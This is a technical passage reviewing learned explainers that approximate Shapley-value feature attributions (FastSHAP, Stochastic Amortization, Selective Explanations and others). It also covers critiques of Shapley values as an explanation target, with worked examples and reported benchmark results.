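An adjusted gradient method can correct only the errors that its few settings allow for. A learned explainer is far more flexible, because it is a separate network, often about as large as the one it explains. It takes an input and returns a score for every feature in one forward pass. For the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁·x₂² with a baseline of zero, it would have to learn two functions:

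φ₁ = x₁ + x₁·x₂²/2

φ₂ = x₁·x₂²/2

At (1, 2), these formulas give Shapley values of 3 and 2. A large enough network can approximate such functions closely, but nobody has the formulas for a real model. Training normally requires examples with correct answers, and computing each answer takes thousands of model runs. Researchers have either done that computation, found a loss function that doesn't need correct answers, or trained on answers that are quick to compute but noisy.

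### Copying precomputed scores

Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller (2021), in *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers*, trained models to predict explanation scores for four text classifiers. They copied each classifier's network, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a score per token, and trained the copy to minimise the squared difference between its scores and precomputed ones. The precomputed scores were Integrated Gradients for two of the classifiers and Shapley values, estimated from 20 sampled token orders, for the other two.

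Instead of training an explainer, one can run the original method with fewer samples. The table shows how many samples that method needed to come closer to the target than the learned explainer did.

| Classifier's task | Target | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rating film reviews | Integrated Gradients, 20 points | More than 5 |
| Sorting news by topic | Integrated Gradients, 25 points | 18 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Shapley values, 20 orders | More than 10 |
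| Recognising paraphrases | Shapley values, 20 orders | More than 19 |

The explainers were also fast. For about 10,000 sentence pairs, sampling took 48 hours and the explainer took two minutes, although the comparison favours the explainer because only the explainer processed the texts in batches. The explainer first had to be trained, which took less than 7 GPU hours, but computing just under 100,000 training labels for the sentence pairs took over 600. In 600 hours, sampling could explain about 124,000 pairs at the speed measured on the test pairs.

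The explainer made some obvious errors. In a positive film review that described an actor as "tormented", it gave that word a strongly negative score, although Integrated Gradients gave the word little weight. Schwarzenberg and colleagues suspect that the explainer had learned what a word usually contributes, and that this outweighed the word's role in that text.

In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) started from the problem that ordinary Shapley estimates for text are unstable. They ran Kernel SHAP on restaurant reviews with different random seeds. With 200 model runs per review, the rank correlation between two estimates for the same review was only 0.16, and even 8,000 runs raised it only to 0.63. Using 25 sampled orders raised it to 0.84 but took about three minutes per review.

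They therefore used 25-order estimates as training labels. Their explainer is the language network BERT with an added linear layer that turns BERT's representation of each token into a score. The table gives the rank correlation of several methods with the 25-order estimates on new texts.

| Method | Restaurant reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 runs | 0.24 | 0.35 |
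| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 runs | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 2 sampled orders | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 3 sampled orders | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Another 25 sampled orders | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The explainer took less than 50 milliseconds per text, and Yang and colleagues report that it was up to 60 times faster than Kernel SHAP with 200 runs. But Kernel SHAP is a weak baseline here, since sampling two or three token orders ranks the tokens about as well as the explainer does.

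If a user can run the model a few more times, the predicted scores can be combined with sampling. Yang and colleagues add them to the marginal contributions from a few sampled orders. This raised the correlation on reviews from 0.52 to 0.64 with two orders, but only from 0.69 to 0.71 with five. The published algorithm adds the prediction to m sets of contributions but divides by m instead of m + 1. With two orders, this makes the scores about 50% too large, but it does not affect their ranking.

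### When the training pays for itself

Yang and colleagues got good results with about 5,000 training reviews. If each text has 100 tokens, a label from 25 sampled orders takes 25·100 + 1 = 2,501 model runs, so 5,000 labels take 12,505,000 runs. Each explanation afterwards takes about one run instead of 2,501, which saves 2,500. The explainer has saved as many runs as its labels took after 12,505,000 / 2,500 = 5,002 further explanations.

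Training adds little to the computation needed for the labels. Ten passes over 5,000 texts take 150,000 runs, counting a forward and backward pass as three runs, which is equivalent to 60 explanations. Each label takes as much computation as one explanation, so the break-even point is close to the number of labels. Someone with only 3,000 texts to explain is better off computing the scores directly.

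This assumes that the user would otherwise sample 25 orders. If a faster method is accurate enough, the explainer takes longer to pay off.

| Alternative method | Runs per explanation | Explanations to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 25 sampled orders | 2,501 | About 5,000 |
| 3 sampled orders | 301 | About 42,000 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 points | 100 to 250 | About 50,000 to 126,000 |

The middle row is the fairest comparison for the restaurant reviews, where three orders matched the explainer's rank correlation.

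### A loss that needs no precomputed scores

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, avoid computing labels altogether. Kernel SHAP finds the Shapley values of one input by fitting an additive function to the outputs for different coalitions. FastSHAP trains a network on the same regression for all inputs at once. If θ stands for the explainer's weights and vₓ for the value function at input x, the loss is

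L(θ) = average over x and S of ( vₓ(S) − vₓ(∅) − Σᵢ φᵢ(x; θ) )²

where the sum runs over the features in coalition S. Training draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to the Kernel SHAP weights. For a classifier, the loss is also averaged over the classes.

For any single input, Kernel SHAP minimises this same average. The Shapley values make it smallest among all scores that satisfy completeness. A sufficiently flexible network can reach the minimum for every input, so the best possible explainer outputs exact Shapley values. Each training step needs only the model's output for a coalition, which it compares with the sum of the predicted scores.

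The loss gives the wrong answer without completeness, as the running example shows. At (1, 2), the only coalitions drawn are x₁ alone, with an output of 1, and x₂ alone, with an output of 0. They are equally likely, so the loss is

½·(1 − φ₁)² + ½·(0 − φ₂)²

Its minimum is at (1, 0), which leaves 4 of the 5 units unassigned. If the scores must sum to 5, the minimum moves to the Shapley values (3, 2), as it did for Kernel SHAP.

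The loss is 4 even at this minimum because no additive function fits the coalition outputs exactly. The size of the loss therefore does not directly measure the explainer's accuracy.

A network does not satisfy completeness automatically, so FastSHAP corrects its output. If the raw scores are rᵢ and there are d features, the corrected scores are

φᵢ = rᵢ + [ vₓ(all) − vₓ(∅) − Σⱼ rⱼ ] / d

The term in brackets is the amount missing from the total, and the correction divides it equally among the features. This is the smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, that produces the right total.

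The correction can't increase the overall squared error. Suppose the raw scores are (4, 0) and the Shapley values are (3, 2). The raw scores sum to 1 less than the Shapley values, so the correction adds 0.5 to each, giving (4.5, 0.5), and the squared error falls from 5 to 4.5. In general, the correction moves every score by the same amount and the remaining errors sum to zero, so the two are at right angles. By Pythagoras' theorem, the original squared error is therefore the remaining squared error plus the squared length of the correction. Individual scores can still get worse, as the score of x₁ does here.

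The correction helps more when applied both during and after training. On census data, the average distance from the Shapley values was 0.023 with the correction at both stages, 0.041 with it only after training, and 0.050 without it.

FastSHAP works with any value function. By default it uses a surrogate, a second network trained to reproduce the original model's output from partly masked inputs. The surrogate approximates the conditional expectation and takes one run per coalition, whereas averaging over background data takes one run per background row for each coalition. Any error in the surrogate carries over into the explanations.

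Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP with sampling on tabular data with 12 to 96 features. Their reference was Kernel SHAP, run to convergence. On three of the datasets, ordinary Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per prediction to match FastSHAP's accuracy. Sampling each feature order together with its reverse needed 200 to 500. More recent estimators such as OddSHAP would probably need fewer.

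### FastSHAP and gradient methods

Jethani and colleagues also tested FastSHAP on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, dividing each image into 196 squares. They could not compute accurate Shapley values for images this large, so they measured how well each method found the squares that affected the classifier's prediction. For the exclusion score, they removed the highest-scoring squares first and recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same, so a lower score is better. For the inclusion score, they added those squares first, so a higher score is better.

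| Method | Exclusion, CIFAR-10 | Exclusion, Imagenette | Inclusion, CIFAR-10 | Inclusion, Imagenette | Minutes per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| GradCAM | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 5.39 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 454 |
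| Kernel SHAP with surrogate | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 460 |

FastSHAP did better than the gradient methods in most columns, but GradCAM practically tied with it on Imagenette exclusion and DeepSHAP on CIFAR-10 inclusion.

Part of FastSHAP's advantage comes from the surrogate. Kernel SHAP's exclusion score on CIFAR-10 improved from 0.64 to 0.54 when it explained the surrogate instead of the original network with a zero baseline. The test also used a network trained on masked images, much like the surrogate, which probably favours methods that explain the surrogate.

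None of these scores measures distance from Shapley values. In the image experiments, Jethani and colleagues also left out the completeness correction, so the proof that the best explainer outputs Shapley values does not apply to the explainer they tested there.

FastSHAP took 694 minutes to train on CIFAR-10 and 146 minutes on Imagenette. Including training, it uses less total computing time than Kernel SHAP after explaining about 1,500 images on CIFAR-10 or 130 on Imagenette. Compared with Integrated Gradients, it uses less only after about 800,000 images on CIFAR-10 or 170,000 on Imagenette. For most users, then, only better explanations or a very short response time would justify choosing FastSHAP over a gradient method.

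### Training on noisy estimates

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, return to ordinary training on labels but use rough estimates that take far fewer model runs. Let a be the Shapley values of an input and e the noise in one estimate, so the label is a + e. Suppose that the noise averages to zero for every input. If the explainer outputs φ, its average squared error on the labels is

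average ‖φ − (a + e)‖² = average ‖φ − a‖² + average ‖e‖²

Expanding the left side also produces the term −2·(φ − a)·e. This averages to zero because φ and a depend only on the input, not on the random estimate used as the label. The noise therefore adds only a constant to the average error, so the explainer that minimises the error on noisy labels also minimises the error on the true Shapley values.

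In the running example, a single sampled order gives (1, 4) or (5, 0) with equal probability. Predicting the Shapley values (3, 2) gives a squared error of 8 for either label. Predicting (5, 0) gives 0 for one label and 32 for the other, for an average of 16. The difference of 8 equals the squared distance between (5, 0) and (3, 2).

The argument fails for biased labels because their errors don't average to zero. If a program always added x₁ first, every label would be (1, 4), and the explainer would learn to predict (1, 4). In general, a perfectly trained explainer has a mean squared error equal to the average squared bias, however many labels it is trained on.

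The same applies to labels from a gradient method, so an explainer trained on Integrated Gradients would learn (7/3, 8/3) for this input. Gradient scores can still be useful as an extra input to the explainer, as Schwarzenberg and colleagues suggest, because training can then correct them.

Covert and colleagues tested the theory on Imagenette, again with 196 patches per image. Even when trained on labels from 512 Kernel SHAP runs, the explainer made predictions that were much more accurate than the labels, because training averages out the noise across similar images. When trained on more accurate labels, it had about the same error as Kernel SHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 runs, about ten times as many as the labels used. Labels from SGD-Shapley, an estimator with a known bias, gave poor results, as the theory predicts.

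They then gave both approaches the same amount of computation. Kernel SHAP used 2,440 runs per image, while the explainer's labels used 2,257 and the training used the rest. The explainer was more accurate for collections of 250 to 10,000 images. Training an explainer can therefore be worthwhile even when there are no further images to explain, because it improves the scores of the images it was trained on. The earlier break-even calculation leaves out this benefit.

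Covert and colleagues found that their explainer was about as accurate as FastSHAP when both used the same amount of computation. Their approach is simpler, since it uses an ordinary regression loss and works with any unbiased estimator.

However, Covert and colleagues prove for linear explainers that noisier labels slow training and that very noisy ones can prevent it from working. They leave open whether a few accurate labels are better than many noisy ones. For example, the 12.5 million runs in the earlier calculation could produce 5,000 labels from 25 orders each or about 124,000 labels from one order each.

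The equation for noisy labels also helps check published errors. Yang and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.0066 between two independent 25-order estimates on restaurant reviews, so the noise in one estimate has a variance of about 0.0033. An explainer measured against such an estimate should have an average error at least this large, but they report 0.0000045 for theirs. The two reported errors are probably on different scales, so the rank correlations are more reliable evidence.

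### Weighted values, agents and language models

*FW-Shapley* (Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian, 2025) applies the same methods to train an explainer for weighted Shapley values. These can emphasise small or large coalitions, whereas ordinary Shapley values give every coalition size the same total weight. Weighted Shapley values do not generally satisfy completeness.

FW-Shapley uses FastSHAP's loss but draws coalitions with different probabilities. Panda and colleagues report that its inclusion scores were 27% higher than FastSHAP's on average. Both methods took 1.4 seconds to explain 1,000 images, compared with 147 seconds for Integrated Gradients and 11 for the plain gradient. As with FastSHAP, the image test does not show how close the attributions are to the values they are meant to estimate.

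The proof that the modified regression gives weighted Shapley values also has a gap. It assumes that neighbouring coalition sizes have nearly equal weights when there are many features, which is false for some settings that Panda and colleagues allow. With their strongest emphasis on small coalitions, the weights of neighbouring sizes among the largest coalitions have a ratio close to 1/16, however many features there are. But the gap may matter little in practice, because the regression gives these coalitions very little weight.

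*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) applies FastSHAP's loss to agents that learn from rewards. The players are the features of the agent's current situation, and the payoff can be the probability of an action or the total reward the agent can expect. The method, FastSVERL, trains one network to estimate the value function and another to predict the Shapley values.

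Explaining an expected reward is harder than explaining a single prediction because the reward depends on a sequence of later decisions. The explanations also go out of date as the agent learns. The value function averages over the situations the agent encounters, so a change in behaviour alters both the action probabilities and the situations in the average. Beechey and Şimşek therefore keep training the explainer as the agent changes, which is more efficient than sampling each explanation from scratch.

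*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) includes a chapter on the BERT-based text explainer from 2023, which handles classifiers, whose output is a number. AT2, which weights attention heads, handles models that write text, but it predicts the effects of random ablations, not Shapley values.

### Unusual inputs and updated models

A learned explainer predicts scores without running the explained model. This makes it fast, but its scores can be wrong with no sign of the error in the calculation. The proofs for FastSHAP and Stochastic Amortization apply to averages over the training distribution, so they do not guarantee accuracy on inputs unlike those in training.

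Schwarzenberg and colleagues tested their explainers only on texts similar to the training texts. Yang and colleagues used an explainer trained on restaurant reviews to explain predictions on film reviews. The rank correlation with 25-order estimates fell from 0.61 to about 0.50, which was still slightly better than Kernel SHAP with 100 runs. But both sets of reviews express positive and negative opinions, so many of the important words are the same. Yang and colleagues advise against relying on such explanations without verifying them.

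A trained explainer can also become outdated when the model changes. Suppose the developers replace the model in the running example with x₁ + x₂². At (1, 2), the output is still 5, but the Shapley values change from (3, 2) to (1, 4). The old explainer still outputs (3, 2), and the completeness correction does not help because these scores still sum to 5. Gradient methods and sampling avoid this problem because they run the current model for each explanation.

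After each model update, the developers can check whether the explainer is still accurate by computing accurate Shapley values for a few recent inputs. If the explainer no longer matches them, it needs new labels or further training. Suppose training a new explainer takes 5,000 labels, each computed from 25 sampled orders. If the model changes every week, training a new explainer each time is justified only if the developers need more than 5,000 explanations a week. Continuing to train the old explainer may take fewer labels if the update is small.

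### Spending more computation on doubtful explanations

Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, try to identify which predictions are poor and improve only those. They propose two ways to do this:

- Train 20 explainers with different random seeds and measure how much their scores vary. Large disagreement suggests that the scores are unreliable.
- Train another network to predict the squared difference between the explainer's scores and sampled estimates.

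The user chooses what share of inputs keeps the fast explanation, and the method selects the inputs with the lowest estimated error. The table gives the mean squared error for all inputs and for the half with the lowest estimated error.

| Data | All inputs | Most reliable half |
|---|---|---|
| Census records | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| News articles, tabular data | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 |
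| Toxic and harmless texts | 0.032 | 0.007 |

On the two text datasets, selecting inputs by the network's predicted errors worked almost as well as selecting them by the true errors. On the news data, selecting by predicted error helped much less.

For the remaining inputs, the method samples some orders or coalitions and combines the results with the prediction:

λ · predicted scores + (1 − λ) · sampled scores

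Monteiro Paes and colleagues sort inputs into groups with similar estimated errors and choose the best λ for each group. For example, suppose the predicted scores have a mean squared error of 0.3, the sampled scores have one of 0.1, and the two errors are unrelated. The best λ is then 0.1/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.25, and mixing the scores reduces the error to 0.25²·0.3 + 0.75²·0.1 = 0.075, which is lower than the error of either set of scores alone.

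The mixture also protects against inaccurate samples. On two of the four datasets, the sampled scores were less accurate than the predictions, so replacing the predictions with them increased the error, whereas mixing the two reduced it.

These improvements cancel much of the saving in computation. For a text with 100 tokens, 12 sampled orders take 1,201 runs. If 20% of texts need them, the average is about 240 runs per explanation, roughly as many as Integrated Gradients takes, and if half of texts do, it is about 600.

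Selective Explanations handles unusual inputs better than it handles model updates. Explainers trained with different seeds often give different scores for an unfamiliar input, although they can make the same error because they learned from the same data. After an update, all 20 explainers may still give similar scores, but for the old model. The network that predicts errors has the same weakness, since it also learned from the old model.

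### Networks that output their own Shapley values

Another approach is to build the explanation into the model itself, so that retraining the model also changes its explanations. ShapNets, described earlier, do this, but their explanations are exact only in shallow networks, which are less accurate.

HarsanyiNet, a design from 2023, gives exact Shapley values in deeper networks. It uses Harsanyi's form of the value function, a sum of effects that each require a particular group of features to be present. Each hidden neuron that contributes to the output represents one effect. It depends only on the features in its group and outputs zero if any of them is absent. In the running example, one neuron would contribute 1 when x₁ is present and another would contribute 4 when both features are present. Dividing each contribution equally among the features in its group and adding up each feature's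 shares gives the Shapley values.

Computing the Shapley values takes one forward pass because the network has already separated the effects that other methods find by sampling. But the network can represent only as many groups of features as it has neurons, while d features form 2ᵈ possible groups. The Shapley values are also exact only for the definition of an absent feature built into the network.

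ViaSHAP, from 2025, places fewer restrictions on the network. It outputs a score for each feature and adds the scores to get the prediction, so completeness holds by design. Completeness alone would allow (5, 0) as well as (3, 2), so the training combines two losses. One measures prediction error, and the other is a Shapley regression loss similar to FastSHAP's, with the network's own outputs on masked inputs as the coalition values. The resulting scores approximate Shapley values. Giving more weight to the regression loss can improve the explanations but worsen the predictions, and evaluating the masked inputs makes training slower.

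None of these designs can explain a model that already exists. An organisation using one must replace its current model and accept any loss of accuracy, whereas FastSHAP and the other learned explainers leave the original predictions unchanged.

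## Whether Shapley values are the right target to imitate

A model trained to predict Shapley values can be no more useful than the values themselves. The usual argument for imitating them has three steps, each open to challenge: attributions should satisfy the Shapley axioms, only Shapley values do so, and a fast method therefore improves as its scores get closer to them.

### Credit for a feature the model never uses

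The axioms sound reasonable, but they apply to the value function v, not to the model. The dummy axiom may or may not give zero to a feature that the model ignores, depending on how v treats absent features.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that Shapley values can credit a feature the model never uses. Their model, y², takes two features, x and y, but ignores x. Almost all the data consist of the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2) in equal numbers, and the explained input is a very rare row, (5, 5). The model outputs 25 for that row and 2.5 on average, so the two features share a difference of 22.5. Suppose v, the value of a set of features, is the conditional expectation, which is the average output over rows that match the input on those features. Only the row (5, 5) has x = 5, so v is 25 when x alone is present. It is also 25 when y alone is present and when both are. Each feature therefore gets 11.25.

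The same thing happened with a real dataset. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten measurements, and the model ignored seven of them. Conditional-expectation Shapley values gave all seven some credit, while baseline Shapley values gave them none. The conditional-expectation values could badly mislead an auditor checking that a model ignores a protected characteristic.

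Correlated data can also distort the credit for features that the model does use. For example, suppose the model is 100x + y and the data consist of three equally common rows, with (x, y) equal to (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional Shapley value of y is about 16 at (1, 0) and about −8 at (1, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 therefore raises the output by 1 but lowers y's Shapley value by 24, because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1 and so indicates a high output.

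Defenders of the conditional expectation can reply that its Shapley values describe both the data and the model. In the first example, someone who knew only that x = 5 could predict the output perfectly, so the 11.25 correctly measures how much x reveals about the prediction. Credit for an unused feature could be a useful warning to an auditor who suspects that a model reconstructs a protected characteristic from other features.

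That is a fair defence, but the same numbers can't also show what the model computes. If the model were x² instead of y², the shares would be 12 each, so they barely show which feature the model uses.

This affects which methods can imitate the target. The gradient of y² with respect to x is zero everywhere, so Integrated Gradients assigns x zero for any baseline. A learned explainer can reproduce the 11.25 because it can learn from the data that x and y occur together. FastSHAP's default surrogate approximates the conditional expectation, so FastSHAP and Integrated Gradients can differ without either being wrong.

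### Inputs that never occur

A fixed baseline removes the credit for unused features, but it requires running the model on mixtures of the input and the baseline, some of which may be impossible. In the running example, x₁ + x₁·x₂² at (1, 2) with a baseline of (0, 0), suppose x₂ is always twice x₁ in real data. The input and the baseline are then realistic, but the mixtures (1, 0) and (0, 2) never occur.

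Adding the term k·(2x₁ − x₂) to the model doesn't change any prediction on real data, because the term is zero whenever x₂ is twice x₁. But the baseline Shapley values change from (3, 2) to (3 + 2k, 2 − 2k). With k = 1 they are (5, 0), and with k = −1.5 they are (0, 5). A developer could therefore make either feature look irrelevant without changing any prediction a customer would see.

Averaging over background data does not help, because it also mixes features from different rows. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the data lie only on the diagonal of a square. Changing the model's outputs off the diagonal can produce the desired SHAP values without changing its outputs on the data.

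In the running example, the Integrated Gradients shares move by the same 2k, even though every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 2) is realistic. This is because a gradient measures the effect of changing one feature while the other stays fixed, which again takes the model away from real data.

No attribution method can both use only realistic inputs and give no credit to features the model ignores. If x₂ is always twice x₁, the models x₂ and 2x₁ give the same output on all real data, so a method that uses only realistic inputs must give them the same attribution. But a method that gives no credit to ignored features must give all the credit to x₂ for the first model and to x₁ for the second.

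### One theorem, several answers

The axioms give a unique answer only after someone has chosen the value function v. A learned explainer that matched the Shapley values for one of the three common value functions exactly would still be wrong under the other two.

Even "averaging over background data" can mean either drawing whole rows or drawing each feature separately, and the two can give different Shapley values. For the model x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), with half the data at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1), drawing whole rows gives an average output of 0.5 and a Shapley value of 0.25 for each feature. Drawing each feature separately lowers the average to 0.25 and raises each Shapley value to 0.375.

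The 2017 SHAP paper also claimed that Shapley values are the only method satisfying a shorter list of properties: completeness, zero for missing features, and consistency, which means that a feature's share never falls when its contributions rise. It treated symmetry as redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that symmetry is not redundant, because always adding the features in one fixed order also satisfies all three properties. In the running example, adding x₁ first would give (1, 4).

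Even when the axioms apply to the model itself, someone who prefers proportionality to demand monotonicity has no reason to correct Integrated Gradients towards Shapley values.

### Relevant features with a score of zero

A more radical objection is that exact Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare them with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. They found functions for which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves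 that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example, a tree with two features and these outputs:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees this output, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 with no features known, 1 with x₁ known, 1.25 with x₂ known and 1 with both known. These averages give a Shapley value of 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂.

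x₁ gets zero because its contributions cancel. Adding x₁ first raises the expected output by 0.25, and adding it after x₂ lowers that output by 0.25. Its shares also cancel across baselines, since x₁ gets 0.5 with the baseline (0, 0) and −0.5 with (0, 1). A user who saw the shares for each baseline separately would notice that x₁ matters.

One reply is that relevance concerns what guarantees the output, while Shapley values divide the difference between the output and its average among the features. When x₁ is unknown, learning that x₂ = 1 does raise the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25.

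*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers several possible criticisms, partly by pointing out that Shapley values also fail to match adversarial examples, which are changes to the input that alter the prediction. In the tree, changing x₂ alone never alters the output. So the objection is strong when someone uses the ranking to decide which feature to change or double-check, but much weaker when they only want to account for the difference from the average.

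By this standard, some of the simplest scores do better than exact Shapley values. If changing one feature alone can alter the output, that feature is relevant. Ablation therefore always gives an irrelevant feature a score of zero, and so does the gradient of a smooth model, provided that any change in the output counts. Ablating x₁ in the tree changes the output from 1 to 1.5, and ablating x₂ changes nothing. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a continuous model in which x₁ has a Shapley value of zero. At the explained input, the model's output rises with x₁ and is flat in x₂, so the local slopes rank the features correctly.

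Ablation and gradients can fail in the other direction, by giving relevant features a score of zero. Both methods do this to both features of the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), where the two features are relevant if they are never negative.

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but set v to 1 if a coalition is sufficient and 0 if it is not. This gives (1, 0) for the tree and (1/2, 1/2) for the saturated function. Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates these values by sampling feature orders. For complex models it checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so the guarantee covers only that sample.

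Létoffé and colleagues compared the five features ranked highest by nuSHAP with SHAP's top five on 11 datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.84 for the iris flower data, about 0.7 for one other dataset, and below 0.55 for the remaining nine, including zero for handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the first two datasets but fair for several of the others. An explainer trained to match SHAP would be a poor substitute for nuSHAP on most of this data.

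### SHAP on the internal features of a language model

Even if the theoretical objections are sound, Shapley values could be better in practice at finding the features that matter. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests this inside GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The test uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's internal state at the seventh layer as a list of 32,768 features, most of them inactive at any one time.

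They trained two classifiers to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive. One was a logistic regression on all the features, with 76% accuracy. The other was a network with 32 hidden neurons on 116 selected features, with 74% accuracy. They then explained both classifiers with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the gradient times the difference from the baseline, and scored each feature by the size of the classifier's weights.

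Each feature's real effect was measured by changing the feature inside GPT-2 and recording how much the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed. Ablation sets the feature to zero, and steering adds a fixed amount to it. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of the score and the size of the effect.

| Classifier | Score | Steering, 116 features | Ablation, 20 features |
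|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.256 | −0.045 |
| Logistic regression | Weights | 0.096 | −0.183 |
| Small network | SHAP | 0.279 | 0.194 |
| Small network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | 0.114 |
| Small network | Gradient × difference | 0.197 | −0.068 |
| Small network | Weights | −0.011 | −0.403 |

SHAP did not beat Integrated Gradients. On the logistic regression, the three attribution methods are identical because the model is linear. On the small network, SHAP and Integrated Gradients tied in the steering test. SHAP was slightly ahead in the ablation test, but with 20 features a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be distinguishable from zero, and all the attribution methods were well below that. In the steering test, only the values of 0.256, 0.278 and 0.279 were still significant after correcting for multiple tests.

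The attributions were worse at predicting the direction of an effect. In the steering test, their correlations with that direction ranged from −0.157 to −0.031, while the plain weights of the logistic regression reached 0.410.

A larger ablation test used 100 sentences and only the features active in each. SHAP scores computed for the individual sentence had an average correlation of 0.20 with the size of the effects for the logistic regression and 0.08 for the network. Scores averaged over 2,000 sentences correlated more strongly, at 0.29 and 0.37. Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested whether SHAP scores identified the features that changed when a sentiment word was added or removed. They worked fairly well for added words, with a score of 0.79 where guessing gives 0.5, but the score for removed words was only 0.52.

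These results are weaker evidence about exact Shapley values than they seem. The SHAP scores for the small network came from DeepSHAP, which is itself a fast approximation. The attributions also explain the classifier, while the interventions measure effects on GPT-2. A classifier can rely on a feature that GPT-2 hardly uses to predict the next word, and a perfect explanation of the classifier would then fail the test. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because people usually study such features to learn about the language model.

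The study undermines the common practice of checking attribution methods against each other. On the small network, the three methods agreed with each other, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but only weakly with the measured effects. A fast method that reproduces SHAP's ranking may therefore still miss the features that most affect the language model.

### What exact Shapley values leave open

Some questions about a model can't be answered from its Shapley values, however accurate they are. For example, the models x and 3x − 2x² have a single feature, x, and both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the explained input x = 1. By completeness, x has a Shapley value of 1 in both. But the slopes at x = 1 are 1 and −1, so raising x slightly increases the first model's output and decreases the second's.

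Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this point in impossibility theorems published in 2024. The theorems cover attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. If the class of possible models is rich enough, such attributions can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output, even though a single gradient answers that question in the example.

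Günther and colleagues ask how much we can learn about a model from an explanation. Suppose we know only that the model belongs to some class. Its prediction at a given input rules out every model in the class with a different output there, and the explanation rules out those with different attributions. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models are less flexible as a group. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best model in the group can match random labels of +1 and −1 on randomly drawn points.

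They prove that SHAP values are not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. When absent features are averaged over background data, every coalition except the empty one keeps at least one feature at its actual value. For an input of (1, 2), the SHAP values therefore depend only on the model's outputs where x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 2, and on its average output. If the features are continuous, new data almost never fall exactly on those two lines. A deep enough tree can take the values on those lines that produce the given SHAP values, fit any labels at the sampled points, and adjust its outputs elsewhere to keep its average correct.

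The result also holds for sums of deep trees that each use one feature. This is surprising because SHAP works best on such models, where each feature's share is exactly its tree's output minus that tree's average output. Although the share is correct, we can infer almost nothing from it about the tree's output at other values of the feature.

SHAP becomes informative if the tree's depth has a known limit and enough points are sampled. Similarly, gradients are not informative about all differentiable functions, but they become informative if the slopes are bounded and can't change too quickly.

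These theorems concern the worst case, in which we know nothing about the model except its class. Developers usually know more than that about a trained network, which is not an arbitrary function. The definition also counts an explanation as "informative" if it reduces flexibility even slightly, so we might still learn very little from one. And the theorems show that a user can't draw conclusions about other inputs from SHAP's division of credit alone, but they don't show that SHAP divides the credit for the explained prediction badly.

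A perfect imitation of SHAP would have the same limits, because the proofs already assume exact Shapley values and the same outputs rule out the same models. More samples or better training can remove only the error in estimating Shapley values.

Günther and colleagues prove that, for models with bounded slopes, a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a guarantee that gradients change only slowly within some distance of the input. Checking nearby inputs for this stability takes less computation with gradients than with Shapley values. For a model with 20 features, computing gradients at 100 nearby inputs takes 200 to 500 model evaluations, while estimating Shapley values at the same inputs from 25 sampled orders takes 50,100. Such a check provides only evidence of stability, since the gradient could still change sharply between the points tested.

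### Choosing a target by its use

If a user wants to know what happens when parts of the input are removed, the effects of ablation are a more direct target than Shapley values, as in AT2. They are also easier to verify, because each ablation takes one model run and the user can compare the measured effect with the predicted one.

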